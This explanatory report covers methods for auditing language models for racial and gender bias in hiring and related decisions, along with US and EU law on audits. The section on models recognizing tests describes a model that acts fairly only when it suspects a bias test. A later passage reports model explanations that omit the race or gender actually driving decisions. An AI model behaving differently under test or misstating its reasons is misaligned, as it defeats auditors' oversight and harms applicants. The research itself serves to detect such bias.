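
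Post-training thus has a measured effect on hiring decisions, but researchers can mostly only guess which part of it is responsible. Wang and colleagues examined the safety examples that developers used to train Olmo 3, an open model. Examples that advocate equal treatment were 34% rarer for disability than for gender, and 40% rarer than for race. This might explain why disabled candidates fared worse, but the researchers didn't test whether changing the examples would change the model's decisions. They could test this directly by training one base model twice, with and without the examples about equal treatment, and submitting the same pairs of applications to both versions.

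## How the construction of a test changes its result

Two tests of the same model can give different results about which group it favors. The tests usually differ in their applications, names, instructions and answer format at once, so comparing their results can't show which difference mattered. To find out, a researcher has to change one part of a test and keep the rest the same.

### Higher ratings but lower ranks

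*FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) tested fourteen models on appeals for charitable aid, in which people asked for help with rent, medical bills or education. Each appeal came in versions with white, Black, Hispanic and Asian names. The models rated appeals one at a time from 1 to 5, ranked several side by side, or divided $10,000 among the people who wrote them.

The models rated Black claimants 0.09 points higher than white claimants, Hispanic claimants 0.06 higher and Asian claimants 0.05 higher. But when ranking claimants, the same models placed Asian claimants 0.067 positions behind white claimants and treated Black and white claimants the same. Whether the models favored Asian or white claimants therefore depended on the format. Both effects are tiny. A gap of 0.067 positions is equivalent to losing one place in one list out of 15.

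Lukk also varied how obvious the comparison was. In transparent lists, the appeals were identical except for the names. In disguised lists, they also described different situations, which Lukk balanced across the groups. The median model divided the money equally in every transparent list that varied race, but in only 2% of the disguised ones. The average gap between white claimants and the other groups rose from $36 in the transparent lists to $121 in the disguised ones.

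Some of this rise may be noise. Lukk averaged the size of each model's gap regardless of its direction, so random differences between models can't cancel out. Weighing one story against another can easily produce such differences, which equal division rules out.

The format also matters in tests of gender bias. Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026) ran ten tests of occupational gender bias on ten models in *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking*. Tests that required a decision mostly favored women, while the models' free-form writing followed the usual stereotypes about men's and women's jobs. Eight of the tests detected bias, but their rankings of the most biased models matched no better than chance.

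Each test had only 12 to 40 questions, too few to rank similar models reliably. Guey and colleagues therefore added six weaker models, which differed more from one another. In several tests, the two halves of the questions then ranked the models more consistently, but the rankings from different tests still did not agree. An employer who uses one of these tests to pick the least biased model may well pick a different model using another test.

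### The same comparison in hiring, lending and triage

Vohra and Ravikiran asked whether Lukk's reversal also occurs in hiring, consumer lending and medical triage (deciding how urgently patients need care). For each domain, they took 12 profiles without demographic details and paired each with the 40 names Lukk had used. The models were Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and two open models, Qwen3.5-397B and Kimi K3. Including several follow-up tests, they made 40,726 requests.

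Each model rated the applications from 1 to 5, accepted or rejected them, and ranked them in lists of four, with ties allowed. Some lists were transparent and some disguised, as in Lukk's study.

Before collecting any data, Vohra and Ravikiran chose as their primary test whether the gap between Black and white job applicants changed direction between rating and ranking. They found no such change. The gap differed by 0.01 standard deviations between the two formats, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.15 to +0.17. They also planned 36 comparisons, covering Black, Hispanic, Asian and female applicants in each domain and format. None was statistically significant after correction for multiple testing.

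The ratings still suggest a small advantage for Black applicants. Black applicants scored 0.047 points higher than white applicants in hiring, about half the gap Lukk found, and 0.045 points higher in lending. Both confidence intervals exclude zero before the correction. In the yes-or-no format, the callback gap in hiring was only 0.2 percentage points, and the confidence interval excludes gaps of more than half a percentage point in either direction.

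The primary test doesn't quite match Lukk's result, because he found a reversal for Asian claimants and no ranking penalty for Black claimants. For Asian job applicants, Vohra and Ravikiran's estimate of the difference between formats has an interval from −0.29 to +0.24 standard deviations, wide enough to include a reversal as large as Lukk's.

Vohra and Ravikiran also ran Lukk's appeals on their five models. The estimates were in the same directions as his, but both intervals included zero. The reversal may therefore depend on something about charitable appeals, or it may be too small for this test to detect. They suggest that part of the reversal could also come from forcing models to rank equal candidates, which their own instructions did not do.

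### Could the test have found a gap?

Finding no gap is informative only if the test could have found one. To check this, Vohra and Ravikiran added gaps of known size to the triage rankings and tested whether their usual analysis recovered them.

| Planted | Recovered | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.12 to 0.17 |
| 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.07 to 0.22 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.14 to 0.25 |
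| 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.33 to 0.62 |

The analysis reliably detected the two larger gaps. It estimated the smaller ones fairly well but couldn't distinguish them from zero. Lukk's penalty of 0.067 positions would be about 0.06 standard deviations on this scale, so this check doesn't show that the test could have detected a penalty that small.

Adding an artificial gap between groups to the rankings tests only whether the analysis can detect it. It can't show whether the models processed the names or interpreted the task correctly. To check the whole procedure, an auditor could instruct a model to favor one group slightly and see whether the audit detects the bias.

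A test's results can also vary when nothing important has changed, and it helps to know by how much. Kumar (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, compared stereotype scores across languages. To avoid mistaking noise for bias, Kumar first measured how much the English scores changed when the questions were merely reworded. Kumar then introduced shifts on purpose to confirm that the test caught them, since a test that missed them could also miss real bias.

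### How large a gap could remain?

An equivalence bound is the largest gap that remains compatible with the data after a test finds no significant gap. A researcher chooses a margin, such as the smallest gap that would matter in practice. If the whole confidence interval lies within the margin, the researcher can rule out a gap that large. Researchers usually use a 90% interval, because this tests each end of the margin at the 5% level.

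Vohra and Ravikiran set their margin for ranking at 0.067 positions, the penalty Lukk had found for Asian claimants. Their first 150 disguised hiring lists were too few, with a bound of 0.174 positions. They then collected another 600. With all 750 lists, Black applicants ranked 0.008 positions higher than white applicants, with a standard error of 0.027. The 90% interval is

0.008 ± 1.645 × 0.027, or about −0.036 to +0.052.

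The end of the interval farther from zero is 0.052, which is inside the margin of 0.067. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore conclude that any ranking penalty for Black applicants in hiring is at most 0.052 positions. The data support a slightly lower limit of about 0.036 positions, because the 0.052 end is on the side that favors Black applicants.

The 600 new lists alone give a 95% interval from −0.054 to +0.064, which also lies inside the margin. The conclusion is therefore unlikely to be the result of collecting more data after seeing the first result in order to get a desired answer.

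The conclusion covers only Black applicants in hiring. In lending and triage, the smallest ranking gaps the study could reliably detect were 0.132 and 0.232 positions, so it could easily have missed a penalty of 0.067. For ratings in hiring, the bound was 0.084 points against a margin of 0.090, which rules out an advantage for Black applicants as large as Lukk's but not one slightly smaller.

Findings of "no difference" vary in how large a difference they rule out. In the first study of *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) found no difference by race or sex that remained significant after correction. They could rule out differences of more than one point in the models' 0-to-10 ratings of pain severity, but they couldn't rule out differences of about 20 percentage points in decisions about strong opioids.

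### Who comes first in the list

The largest effect Vohra and Ravikiran measured in the disguised lists came from the order of the candidates. Those at the top of a list gained 0.11 positions, with a confidence interval from 0.03 to 0.18. That is about 0.09 standard deviations, compared with 0.05 for the largest difference by race or gender in the same format. The estimates are too imprecise to be sure that order mattered more.

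If an auditor always put the white applicant first, the advantage of being listed first would look like a preference for white applicants. Shuffling the order fixes this on average. A more precise solution is a Graeco-Latin square, which Vohra and Ravikiran used to balance race, position and quality at the same time. In the example below, 1 is the strongest application and 4 the weakest.

| List | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
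|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | White, 1 | Black, 2 | Hispanic, 3 | Asian, 4 |
| B | Black, 3 | White, 4 | Asian, 1 | Hispanic, 2 |
| C | Hispanic, 4 | Asian, 3 | White, 2 | Black, 1 |
| D | Asian, 2 | Hispanic, 1 | Black, 4 | White, 3 |

Across the four lists, each group appears once in every position and once at every level of quality. An advantage for the first position or for strong applications therefore helps all groups equally. No single list looks like a test of race, because its four applications also differ in quality.

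Balancing the order of applications removes the position effect from an audit, but an employer who submits applications to a model in order of arrival may still give early applicants an advantage every time.

### When the groups have different applications

A composition check compares the quality of the applications in each group of a test to see whether they were equally good. Even when the auditor assigns the names, a small mistake in the assignment schedule can give one racial group better applications than another.

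Suppose an auditor has 12 applications and 40 names, with the names in a repeating order of white, Black, Hispanic and Asian. She matches the first name with the first application and works down both lists, starting each again when it runs out. After 120 requests, every application has appeared under ten names, but all ten come from the same group because 12 and 40 are both multiples of four. The first application, for example, has appeared only under names 1, 5, 9 and so on, which are all white.

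Vohra and Ravikiran made a mistake of this kind when they tested whether rewording the instructions changed the ratings. Under one new wording, applications with Black names averaged 3.01 points and those with white names 3.43. The gap looked like a penalty of 0.32 standard deviations, several times larger than anything else they had found.

However, the applications that received Black names were weaker, and had also scored lower under the original instructions (2.96 versus 3.39). When the researchers compared groups on the same applications, the effect shrank from −0.32 to −0.01. They then repeated the test, giving every application an equal share of names from each group, and again found almost no effect.

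The same problem can arise when an auditor analyzes only some of the results. For example, if a model refuses some requests, the remaining applications may no longer be equally good in each group. The auditor should therefore repeat the check on every subset she reports separately.

### When the model recognizes the test

A model that recognizes a bias test might treat everyone equally during the test and less equally in ordinary use. The risk is greatest when the model sees a list of four applications that are identical except for names associated with four racial groups, because such a list has few plausible purposes other than testing for bias.

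In Vohra and Ravikiran's transparent lists, the models gave all four candidates the same rank every time. They did the same when the four candidates came from the same group and differed only in a hobby or neighborhood. The simplest explanation is that the applications were equally good and the instructions allowed ties, not that the models were hiding a preference.

Comparing people with different hobbies is a better test than the comparison in Lukk's study, because a hobby gives no reason to prefer anyone. Lukk observed that models rarely divided money equally when otherwise identical appeals gave different causes for the person's need, and he took this as evidence that equal division was specific to race and gender. But someone who lost a job in a layoff may have a stronger claim than someone who quit.

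The ties don't show that the models are unbiased either, because a test in which every candidate gets the same rank can't show which one the model would prefer if it had to choose. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore based all their ranking results on the disguised lists.

To measure how often the models recognized a test, the researchers showed each model a request it had received earlier and asked about its purpose. One version of the question offered five answers, including "a test of fairness or demographic bias", and the other let the model answer in its own words. The table shows how often the models called a list a fairness or bias test.

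| What differed between the candidates | Chosen from five answers | In the model's own words |
|---|---|---|
| Race only | 100% | 89% |
| Hobby or neighborhood only | 100% | 89% |
| Race and quality | 70% | 2% |
| Quality, with names from one group | 74% | 5% |

The models recognized the transparent lists under both versions of the question. For the disguised lists, their answers to the two versions were completely different. The 70% is hard to take at face value, because the models chose the same answer even more often for lists that didn't vary race at all. Being offered that answer probably led them to choose it.

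Vohra and Ravikiran treat the two rates as upper and lower limits. The lower rate may be inaccurate because they counted the open answers with a list of keywords that they had not independently validated. They also asked both questions after the ranking, so the answers can't show whether a model suspected a test while it was ranking the candidates.

Gao and colleagues submitted one application per request, which makes the comparison much less obvious to the model. When Vohra and Ravikiran showed models a single application and had them answer in their own words, the models never described it as a fairness test.

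### Adding a company to the instructions

Many tests use short, generic instructions, while an employer's prompt may describe the company and how selective it is. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested whether such details matter. They varied the names and pronouns on real resumes for information technology jobs. Every prompt included one of four instructions against discrimination, ranging from a brief legal reminder to a long statement of principles. One instruction told the model not to favor historically disadvantaged groups.

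With generic prompts, the gaps were close to zero. When the researchers added Meta's name, job locations and a description of its culture from its careers page, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended Black candidates for interviews 6 to 9 percentage points more often than white candidates with the same resume. Across all the models and settings, the gaps reached 12 points and consistently favored Black candidates and women, despite instructions not to discriminate.

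The gaps persisted without Meta's statements about people "from all backgrounds", which the researchers had suspected were the cause. Other details had effects that were hard to predict. Asking the models for a short explanation before the decision removed the racial gap, but telling them to accept only the top 10% of candidates brought it back.

Part of the increase in the gap may come from a stricter cutoff. Mistral Small 24B accepted 87% of applicants under the generic prompt and 40% under the realistic one. When a model accepts nearly everyone, few applicants are close enough to the cutoff for a name to matter. If scores follow a normal distribution, a preference that produces a two-point gap at an 87% acceptance rate would produce a gap of almost four points at 40%. Mistral's gap rose from two points to 11, so the cutoff probably explains only a small part of the change.

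The models' explanations did not reveal the bias. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 resumes for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's race or gender, and none of the explanations mentioned either. In one case, the model accepted a Black woman, citing her transferable military experience, but rejected a white man with the same resume, citing his military background among its reasons. A recruiter who read only one of these explanations would probably find it reasonable.

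Changing the model's activations, the long lists of numbers it uses to represent text, worked better than instructing it. Karvonen and Marks calculated how activations differ on average between Black and white names and between men's and women's names. They then shifted each new application's activations to the midpoint along each of these two differences. This reduced every gap they tested to below 2.5 points. It also reduced gaps when a historically Black college, rather than a distinctive name, signaled the applicant's race, which suggests that the models had been responding to race and not just to unusual names.

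This method requires access to a model's activations, so an employer who rents a closed model can't use it. The study also covered only one occupation, and its prompts typically lacked a detailed job description. The exact gaps may not apply to other jobs or newer models. But the experiment shows that a good result under a generic prompt can disappear when an employer adds ordinary information about itself.

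### Comparing the best and worst of six groups

Tests with many groups often report the difference between the highest and lowest score. That difference grows with the number of groups even if the model ignores group membership. Similarly, if you roll two identical dice, they differ by 1.9 on average, but if you roll six, the highest and lowest differ by 4.1.

Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) found this mistake in an early draft of their study, *AgentFairBench*. They had given the same applications names from six groups (three races and two genders) and measured the gap between the highest and lowest scores. For comparison, they had submitted identical applications twice and measured the difference between the two runs. The gap between groups was about 2.4 times the difference between runs, which they took as evidence of substantial bias.

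But the first number is a range across six scores and the second a range across only two. When noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the expected range is 2.53σ for six scores and 1.13σ for two. Their ratio is

2.53 / 1.13 ≈ 2.25.

An unbiased model would therefore produce a ratio of 2.25, so nearly all of the apparent bias was an artifact. For eight groups the ratio would be 2.52, and for ten 2.73. A similar problem affects yes-or-no decisions. Suppose each decision has an independent 10% chance of being a yes. Two decisions will differ 18% of the time, but six will include both a yes and a no 47% of the time.

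The solution is to compare the spread of scores across six groups with the spread across six runs of the same application under the same name. With this correction, the typical spread across groups was slightly smaller than noise alone would produce. Morla and colleagues also used a randomization test, which shuffles the group labels within each set of six scores many times. If race and gender don't matter, the differences between group averages should look much the same after shuffling.

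If a model scores one group a point lower on every application, the spread of scores within each set may barely change, because the noise is larger than one point. Averaging over many applications reduces the noise but not the difference, so the randomization test can detect the difference in the group's average. Shuffling the group labels can't test the spread itself, because it leaves the highest and lowest scores in each set unchanged.

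The randomization test found significant differences in four of 34 combinations of model, domain and instructions, all in hiring. In each of the four, names of white men received the lowest average score, 1.4 to 2.7 points out of 100 below the highest-scoring group. Each group had only five names, too few to determine whether these differences came from the groups or from particular names.

### Does the null result contradict the small gaps?

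Gao and colleagues found gaps of 0.6 to 3.0 percentage points in favor of Black names in seven of their newer models. Vohra and Ravikiran found almost no callback gap, though their test should have detected one of about half a point. The two results seem to conflict.

| | Gao and colleagues | Vohra and Ravikiran, hiring |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 14, mostly smaller or older | Five newer models |
| Different applications | A new profile for each of 24,024 pairs | 12 profiles |
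| Yes-or-no decisions per model | 48,048 | 480 |
| Names | Distinctively Black and white names from two experiments on employers | 40 names from Elder and Hayes's database, for four racial groups |
| Instructions | Act as a hiring manager for a named company and job | Decide whether to shortlist the application |
| Smallest gap detectable with 80% power | About 0.3 to 0.7 points, depending on the model | About 0.5 points, across all five models |

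The most important difference is probably the number of applications. Vohra and Ravikiran's five models made 600 decisions about Black applicants and 600 about white ones, so a gap of 0.2 percentage points amounts to about one decision. If names had changed decisions as often as they did in Gao and colleagues' test of Qwen3.5-397B, the standard error for 600 pairs would normally have been about one point. The reported standard error was 0.17 points, which suggests the names changed hardly any decisions.

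That could easily happen with 12 profiles. A name matters only if an application is close to the cutoff, and in Gao and colleagues' test only 5.6% of Qwen's pairs had different outcomes. If 5.6% of applications are close enough for a name to matter, a random set of 12 would contain none of them half the time. Adding a thousand names wouldn't help if every profile were clearly good or clearly bad. The detection limit of half a point therefore applies to these 12 profiles, and the limit for applicants in general may be much higher.

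Morla and colleagues' results suggest the same thing. Vohra and Ravikiran took their profiles from the public release of AgentFairBench, which has 12 for hiring. Morla and colleagues found their four significant differences only after doubling the number of hiring profiles to 24.

The ratings fit Gao and colleagues' results better than the decisions do, because a rating can change even when an application is far from the cutoff. Black applicants were rated 0.047 points higher, which is about 0.04 standard deviations. If an employer accepted half of a large and varied group of applicants, a shift of that size would produce a callback gap of roughly 1.6 percentage points. The estimate is imprecise, but its direction and approximate size match the gaps in the newer models that Gao and colleagues tested.

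Only Qwen3.5-397B was in both studies. Gao and colleagues measured a gap of 1.04 points in favor of Black names, while Vohra and Ravikiran found that the model rated Black applicants 0.03 standard deviations higher, a difference that could be due to chance. Vohra and Ravikiran's other four models may really have smaller gaps than the models Gao and colleagues tested. The two studies also used different instructions, and Karvonen and Marks found that naming the company can affect the result, at least in some models.

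The two studies are therefore compatible, but they don't show which of these differences explains why their results differ. Researchers could separate the effects of the applications, the models and the wording by sending Gao and colleagues' 24,024 pairs to the five newer models under both sets of instructions. This would require about 480,000 one-word answers.

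## What laws and regulators accept as evidence

American regulators have traditionally looked at what happened to real applicants, whereas a paired test compares invented applications. Their usual measure is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. If an employer invites 60 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women to interview, the impact ratio for women is 0.45 / 0.60 = 0.75.

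### The four-fifths rule

In 1978 the EEOC and other federal agencies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. The guidelines generally treat a selection rate for one group that is less than four-fifths (0.8) of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact, and the employer then has to justify the procedure. A smaller difference can still count if it is significant "in both statistical and practical terms", and a larger one may not if it rests on small numbers and isn't statistically significant.

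These exceptions are necessary because the ratio doesn't account for the number of applicants. Suppose 10 men and 10 women apply, and a screening model gives each of them a 50% chance of an invitation. If it invites five men and three women, the ratio is 0.6, which fails the four-fifths rule. With groups this small, the model would fail by chance 56% of the time, even though it is fair. With 100 men and 100 women it would fail about 11% of the time, and with 1,000 of each almost never.

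A large employer can pass the four-fifths rule even when its model invites far fewer women than men. If 5,000 men and 5,000 women apply and the model invites 2,500 men and 2,250 women to interview, the women's rate is 0.9 times the men's, which is above the rule's threshold of 0.8. At the men's rate, 250 more women would have had an interview.

The ratio also depends on how selective the employer is. A gap of two percentage points gives a ratio of 0.8 if the rates are 10% and 8%, but 0.98 if they are 92% and 90%. Most of the gaps that Gao and colleagues measured with paired names would give ratios well above the 0.8 threshold. The largest racial gap, three points in Llama-3.1-8B, gives a ratio of about 0.93. Only Claude 3 Haiku, which accepted roughly 28% of the women and 22% of the men, would fall just below 0.8.

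### Two or three standard deviations

Courts often ask instead whether chance could explain the difference. If two groups of n₁ and n₂ applicants have selection rates p₁ and p₂, and p is the rate for everyone together, the difference in standard deviations is

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √(p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)).

For the small employer z is 0.9, which is unremarkable, and for the large one it is 5.0. In two 1977 cases, *Castaneda v. Partida* on jury selection and *Hazelwood School District v. United States* on teacher hiring, the Supreme Court suggested that a difference of more than two or three standard deviations makes chance a doubtful explanation. Two standard deviations correspond roughly to the 5% significance level.

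The two tests gave different results in *Jones v. City of Boston* (2014), in which Black police officers challenged a drug test on hair samples. More than 99% of white officers and cadets had passed it, as had more than 98% of Black ones, so the impact ratio was close to 1. The federal appeals court in Boston still held that the officers had shown a disparate impact, because the difference was statistically significant, and sent the case back to consider whether the city could justify the drug test.

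With enough data, a significance test will find any gap significant, however small. If 500,000 men and 500,000 women apply, selection rates of 50% and 49.7% are three standard deviations apart. A vendor that pools many clients' records could easily reach such numbers. Neither the ratio nor the significance test is enough alone, and a low ratio is better grounds for starting an investigation than for deciding its outcome.

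In a disparate-impact case, an applicant who shows a significant difference must also identify the particular practice that caused it, as *Help Wanted, Screened by Algorithms*, an article on the Workday litigation, explains. If the employer shows that the practice is a business necessity, the applicant can still win by identifying an alternative that would meet the employer's needs without the same impact and that the employer refused to adopt.

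### What selection rates cannot separate

Selection rates depend on both the model's behavior and the qualifications of the people who applied. Suppose two employers each use a model that prefers applicants with a certain certificate. Model A ignores names, while Model B lowers a Black applicant's chance of an invitation by 10 percentage points.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| White applicants with the certificate | 70% | 50% |
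| Black applicants with the certificate | 40% | 75% |
| Chance of an invitation with the certificate | 60% | 60% white, 50% Black |
| Chance of an invitation without it | 20% | 20% white, 10% Black |
| Overall selection rates, white and Black | 48% and 36% | 40% and 40% |
| Impact ratio | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Callback gap in a paired test | 0 points | 10 points |

The employer using model A fails the four-fifths rule, while the employer using model B has equal selection rates because its Black applicants are better qualified. A regulator who looked only at selection rates would investigate model A for disparate treatment instead of model B. Gaebler and colleagues had the same problem with their Texas teaching applications, which is partly why they also ran a paired test.

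But a paired test would clear model A, which could also be a mistake. If the certificate has nothing to do with the job, requiring it is unlawful for the same reason as Duke Power's diploma rule. Similarly, Morla and colleagues treat a decision that changes with the name as evidence about how a model decides, which an impact ratio doesn't provide. They think a complete audit should report both, along with any gap in scores.

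### Equal totals and unequal steps

Hiring usually has several stages, and a disparity at one stage can be hidden in the overall results. Under the federal guidelines, agencies do not normally examine the individual stages if the process as a whole has no adverse impact.

The Supreme Court took a stricter view in *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982). Connecticut required candidates for promotion to pass a written test. About 54% of the Black candidates passed, compared with 80% of the white candidates, a ratio of 0.68. The state then promoted 23% of the Black candidates and 14% of the white ones. The Court held that this favorable overall result was no defense, because Title VII protects the individuals whom the test eliminated. A screening model is a similar early step, so an employer can't excuse its impact on a group by later hiring enough people from that group.

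*Applied and Filtered* (2026), a study of Barcelona's public employment agency, found several such steps. Women were 51.5% of the people registered with the agency and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. An audit of these totals alone would have missed the impact ratios of 0.79 in shortlisting for jobs with mid-range salaries and 0.76 for full-time jobs. It would also have missed persistent salary gaps within 15 of 20 sectors.

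### New York City's Local Law 144

In July 2023 New York City became the first place to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. Local Law 144 applies to any "automated employment decision tool" that "substantially assist[s] or replace[s]" human judgment. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a tool meets this test under the city's rules if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer who gives the model's score the same weight as the recruiter's opinion can therefore argue that the law doesn't apply.

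A covered employer must hire an independent auditor every year, post a summary of the results on its website, and tell candidates that it uses the tool. The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, took these categories from a federal reporting form, and they don't include age or disability.

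If the tool accepts or rejects candidates, the auditor compares the groups' selection rates. If it scores them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median for the whole sample. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), who work at Holistic AI, a company that performs such audits, argue in *Local Law 144* that the median method can't reliably detect bias because it doesn't account for how far scores fall above or below the median. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply and half of each group score above the median, but men have 18 of the 20 highest scores. The published ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 1. If the employer interviews only the top 20, the ratio of interview rates is 0.02 / 0.18, or 0.11.

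The law sets no minimum ratio and doesn't require an employer to fix a disparity. It also leaves much of the method open. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, point out that an auditor may examine the tool alone, the whole hiring process, or something in between. The required calculations don't involve changing a name, so model B in the example above would receive a flawless report.

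### What employers published

In the fall of 2023, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers as if they were looking for a job. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that the students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. No one can tell how many of the other employers broke the law, because some may not use such a tool and others may have decided that the law doesn't cover theirs. Wright and colleagues call this null compliance. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

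Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in these reports were below 0.8, but employers with bad results may not have published them. The law gives them a reason not to, because a low ratio could help someone sue them, while the fine for a violation is between $500 and $1,500 a day. Wright and colleagues report that several auditors said clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. In *Auditing Work*, Groves and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 experts and practitioners and concluded that the law had failed to create an effective auditing regime.

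*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) covers a larger collection of 116 audits from 44 reports, and 53% of the audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. This figure isn't directly comparable with the nine low ratios in 386, because each audit can contain many ratios. An audit that covers two sexes, seven racial or ethnic groups and all 14 combinations has 23. If 2.3% of ratios were low at random, about 42% of such audits would contain at least one low ratio.

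When groups are small, the ratio of the lowest selection rate to the highest is likely to be low even without bias. If every applicant in 14 groups of 50 had a 50% chance of selection, the highest and lowest rates would typically be about 62% and 38%, a ratio of about 0.6. The city lets auditors leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data. This reduces the noise somewhat, but the applicants left out are mostly Indigenous.

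Many applicants don't state their race or sex, and 83% of the audits lacked this information for some of them. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much the missing people could matter. If a of n known applicants from a group were selected and x applicants are unidentified, the group's true selection rate lies between

a / (n + x) and (a + x) / (n + x).

For example, suppose the tool selected 50 of 100 women, and another 50 applicants left the question blank. If all 50 were women, the selection rate for women could be from 33% to 67%, depending on how many of them were selected. If the rate for men was 50%, the ratio of the women's rate to the men's could be as low as 0.67.

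Up to 70% of the published ratios could be below 0.8 if all the unidentified applicants belonged to a single group, which is unlikely. If they resemble the other applicants, the share falls to 28%, which still leaves a lot of doubt about audits that appear to pass.

In 54% of the audits, at least one ratio was above 1, which is impossible if the auditor divides by the highest rate, as the rules require. Auditors may pool data from several employers, so an employer can post an audit that contains few or none of its own decisions. They may also use test data when there isn't enough real data. One audit's test data included applicant scores produced by a random number generator, so it couldn't reveal anything about the tool.

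### How the city enforced the law

The New York State Comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it ineffective in a December 2025 report. The department had checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations among the same companies. When they called the city's 311 hotline to make test complaints, 75% of the calls never reached the department, according to DLA Piper.

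Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer. They work for DCI Consulting, which performs bias audits under the law. The department agreed to adopt 10 of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. But it declined to investigate why it receives so few complaints or to search for violations nobody has reported. It said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance.

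This leaves enforcement dependent on applicants, who often can't tell from a rejection whether the employer used a tool at all.

### The case against Workday

In the United States, Derek Mobley sued Workday in 2023, arguing that its hiring screening tools had a disparate impact on applicants because of race, age and disability. In May 2025 Judge Rita Lin let the age claim proceed as a nationwide collective action. Fisher Phillips' *Discrimination Lawsuit Over Workday's AI Hiring Tools Can Proceed as Class Action* reports that she saw a question common to the applicants, whether Workday's recommendation system disadvantages those over forty.

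Workday replied in January 2026 that the federal age discrimination law doesn't let job applicants bring disparate-impact claims. HR Dive reports that two federal appeals courts agree, but that the California court had rejected this reading in 2017. The judge ruled on Workday's motion on March 6. In *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, Bussing says he thinks the order changed little and that commentators exaggerated its importance.

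*California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, 2026) summarizes the June 22, 2026 ruling on a revised complaint by Mobley and three other applicants. The judge allowed claims under California's Fair Employment and Housing Act because the applicants alleged that Workday designs and runs its tools from its California headquarters. The claims can cover applicants who live in other states, and Workday can be directly liable for its own part in the screening, whether or not its customers are liable.

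She also allowed one applicant to argue that the tools treat signs of illness, such as medical leave, as a reason to reject people. But she dismissed another applicant's claim of discrimination against Asian Americans, because the applicant hadn't asked for permission to add it.

None of this shows that Workday's tools discriminate, because at this stage a judge assumes the allegations are true and asks only whether the law would then provide a remedy. To prove a disparate impact, the applicants will need data on how the tools treated different groups. Maatman and colleagues note that the same court had already issued an order about bias testing and access to applicant data. A paired test could add evidence that the tools respond to a particular signal, such as a graduation year that reveals an applicant's age, but it couldn't replace the data on different groups.

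### Federal policy since 2025

In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop, as far as possible, basing enforcement on disparate impact. AGG's *What Employers Need to Know About the EEOC’s Rescission of Affirmative Action* explains that the EEOC's enforcement plan for 2025 to 2029 accordingly gives priority to disparate treatment. A regulator with that priority should be more interested in paired tests than in impact ratios, although the plan doesn't depend on either.

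The agency also plans to rescind its interpretation of the 1978 guidelines, which the Justice Department declared unconstitutional in June 2026. Its regulatory agenda projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027, according to the National Law Review. The EEOC says the change would not affect how other agencies apply the guidelines. The four-fifths rule was never binding on courts, which can still use statistical tests in workers' lawsuits.

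Data on race and sex may also become scarcer. In July 2026 the EEOC proposed to end the reports in which employers state the race and sex of their workforce. Employers could still collect this information about applicants, but they would have one less reason to do so. New York City's rules use one of the reports, the EEO-1, to define the groups in a bias audit, so the city may have to write its own list if the reports end.

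### Illinois, California and Colorado

State law is moving in the other direction, though requirements vary by state. Since January 1, 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in hiring if it has the effect of discriminating against a protected group, even unintentionally. Employers also may not use zip codes as a proxy for protected groups, and must tell applicants when they use AI. The statute doesn't require an audit or specify a statistical test, so the parties to a case would have to argue about what counts as proof.

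California comes closest to treating a bias test as evidence. Its civil rights regulations on automated decisions, in force since October 1, 2025, make an employer's anti-bias testing relevant to a discrimination claim or a defense. A court can consider the quality, scope and date of the testing, its results, and the employer's response, as well as the absence of any testing. A single generic test that an employer ran two years ago and then ignored would probably not help its defense much. Employers must keep the data from their automated systems for at least four years, which should make it easier to reconstruct a decision.

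Colorado passed a broader law in 2024 that would have required employers to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination and to assess their systems every year. The legislature postponed it, then replaced it in May 2026, before it had taken effect, with a narrower law that applies from January 1, 2027. The new law relies mainly on notices, explanations of unfavorable decisions and human review. These may help an applicant correct a factual error, but she can't learn from an explanation of one decision how the model would have treated the same application under another name.

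### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 classifies AI systems that filter job applications or evaluate candidates as high-risk. A company that provides such a system must manage its risks, keep technical documentation, and examine its training and test data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination. An employer that uses one must assign trained people to oversee it, keep its logs for at least six months, and inform the workers and applicants it affects.

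These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but EU lawmakers postponed them to December 2, 2027. Existing European laws against discrimination apply in the meantime.

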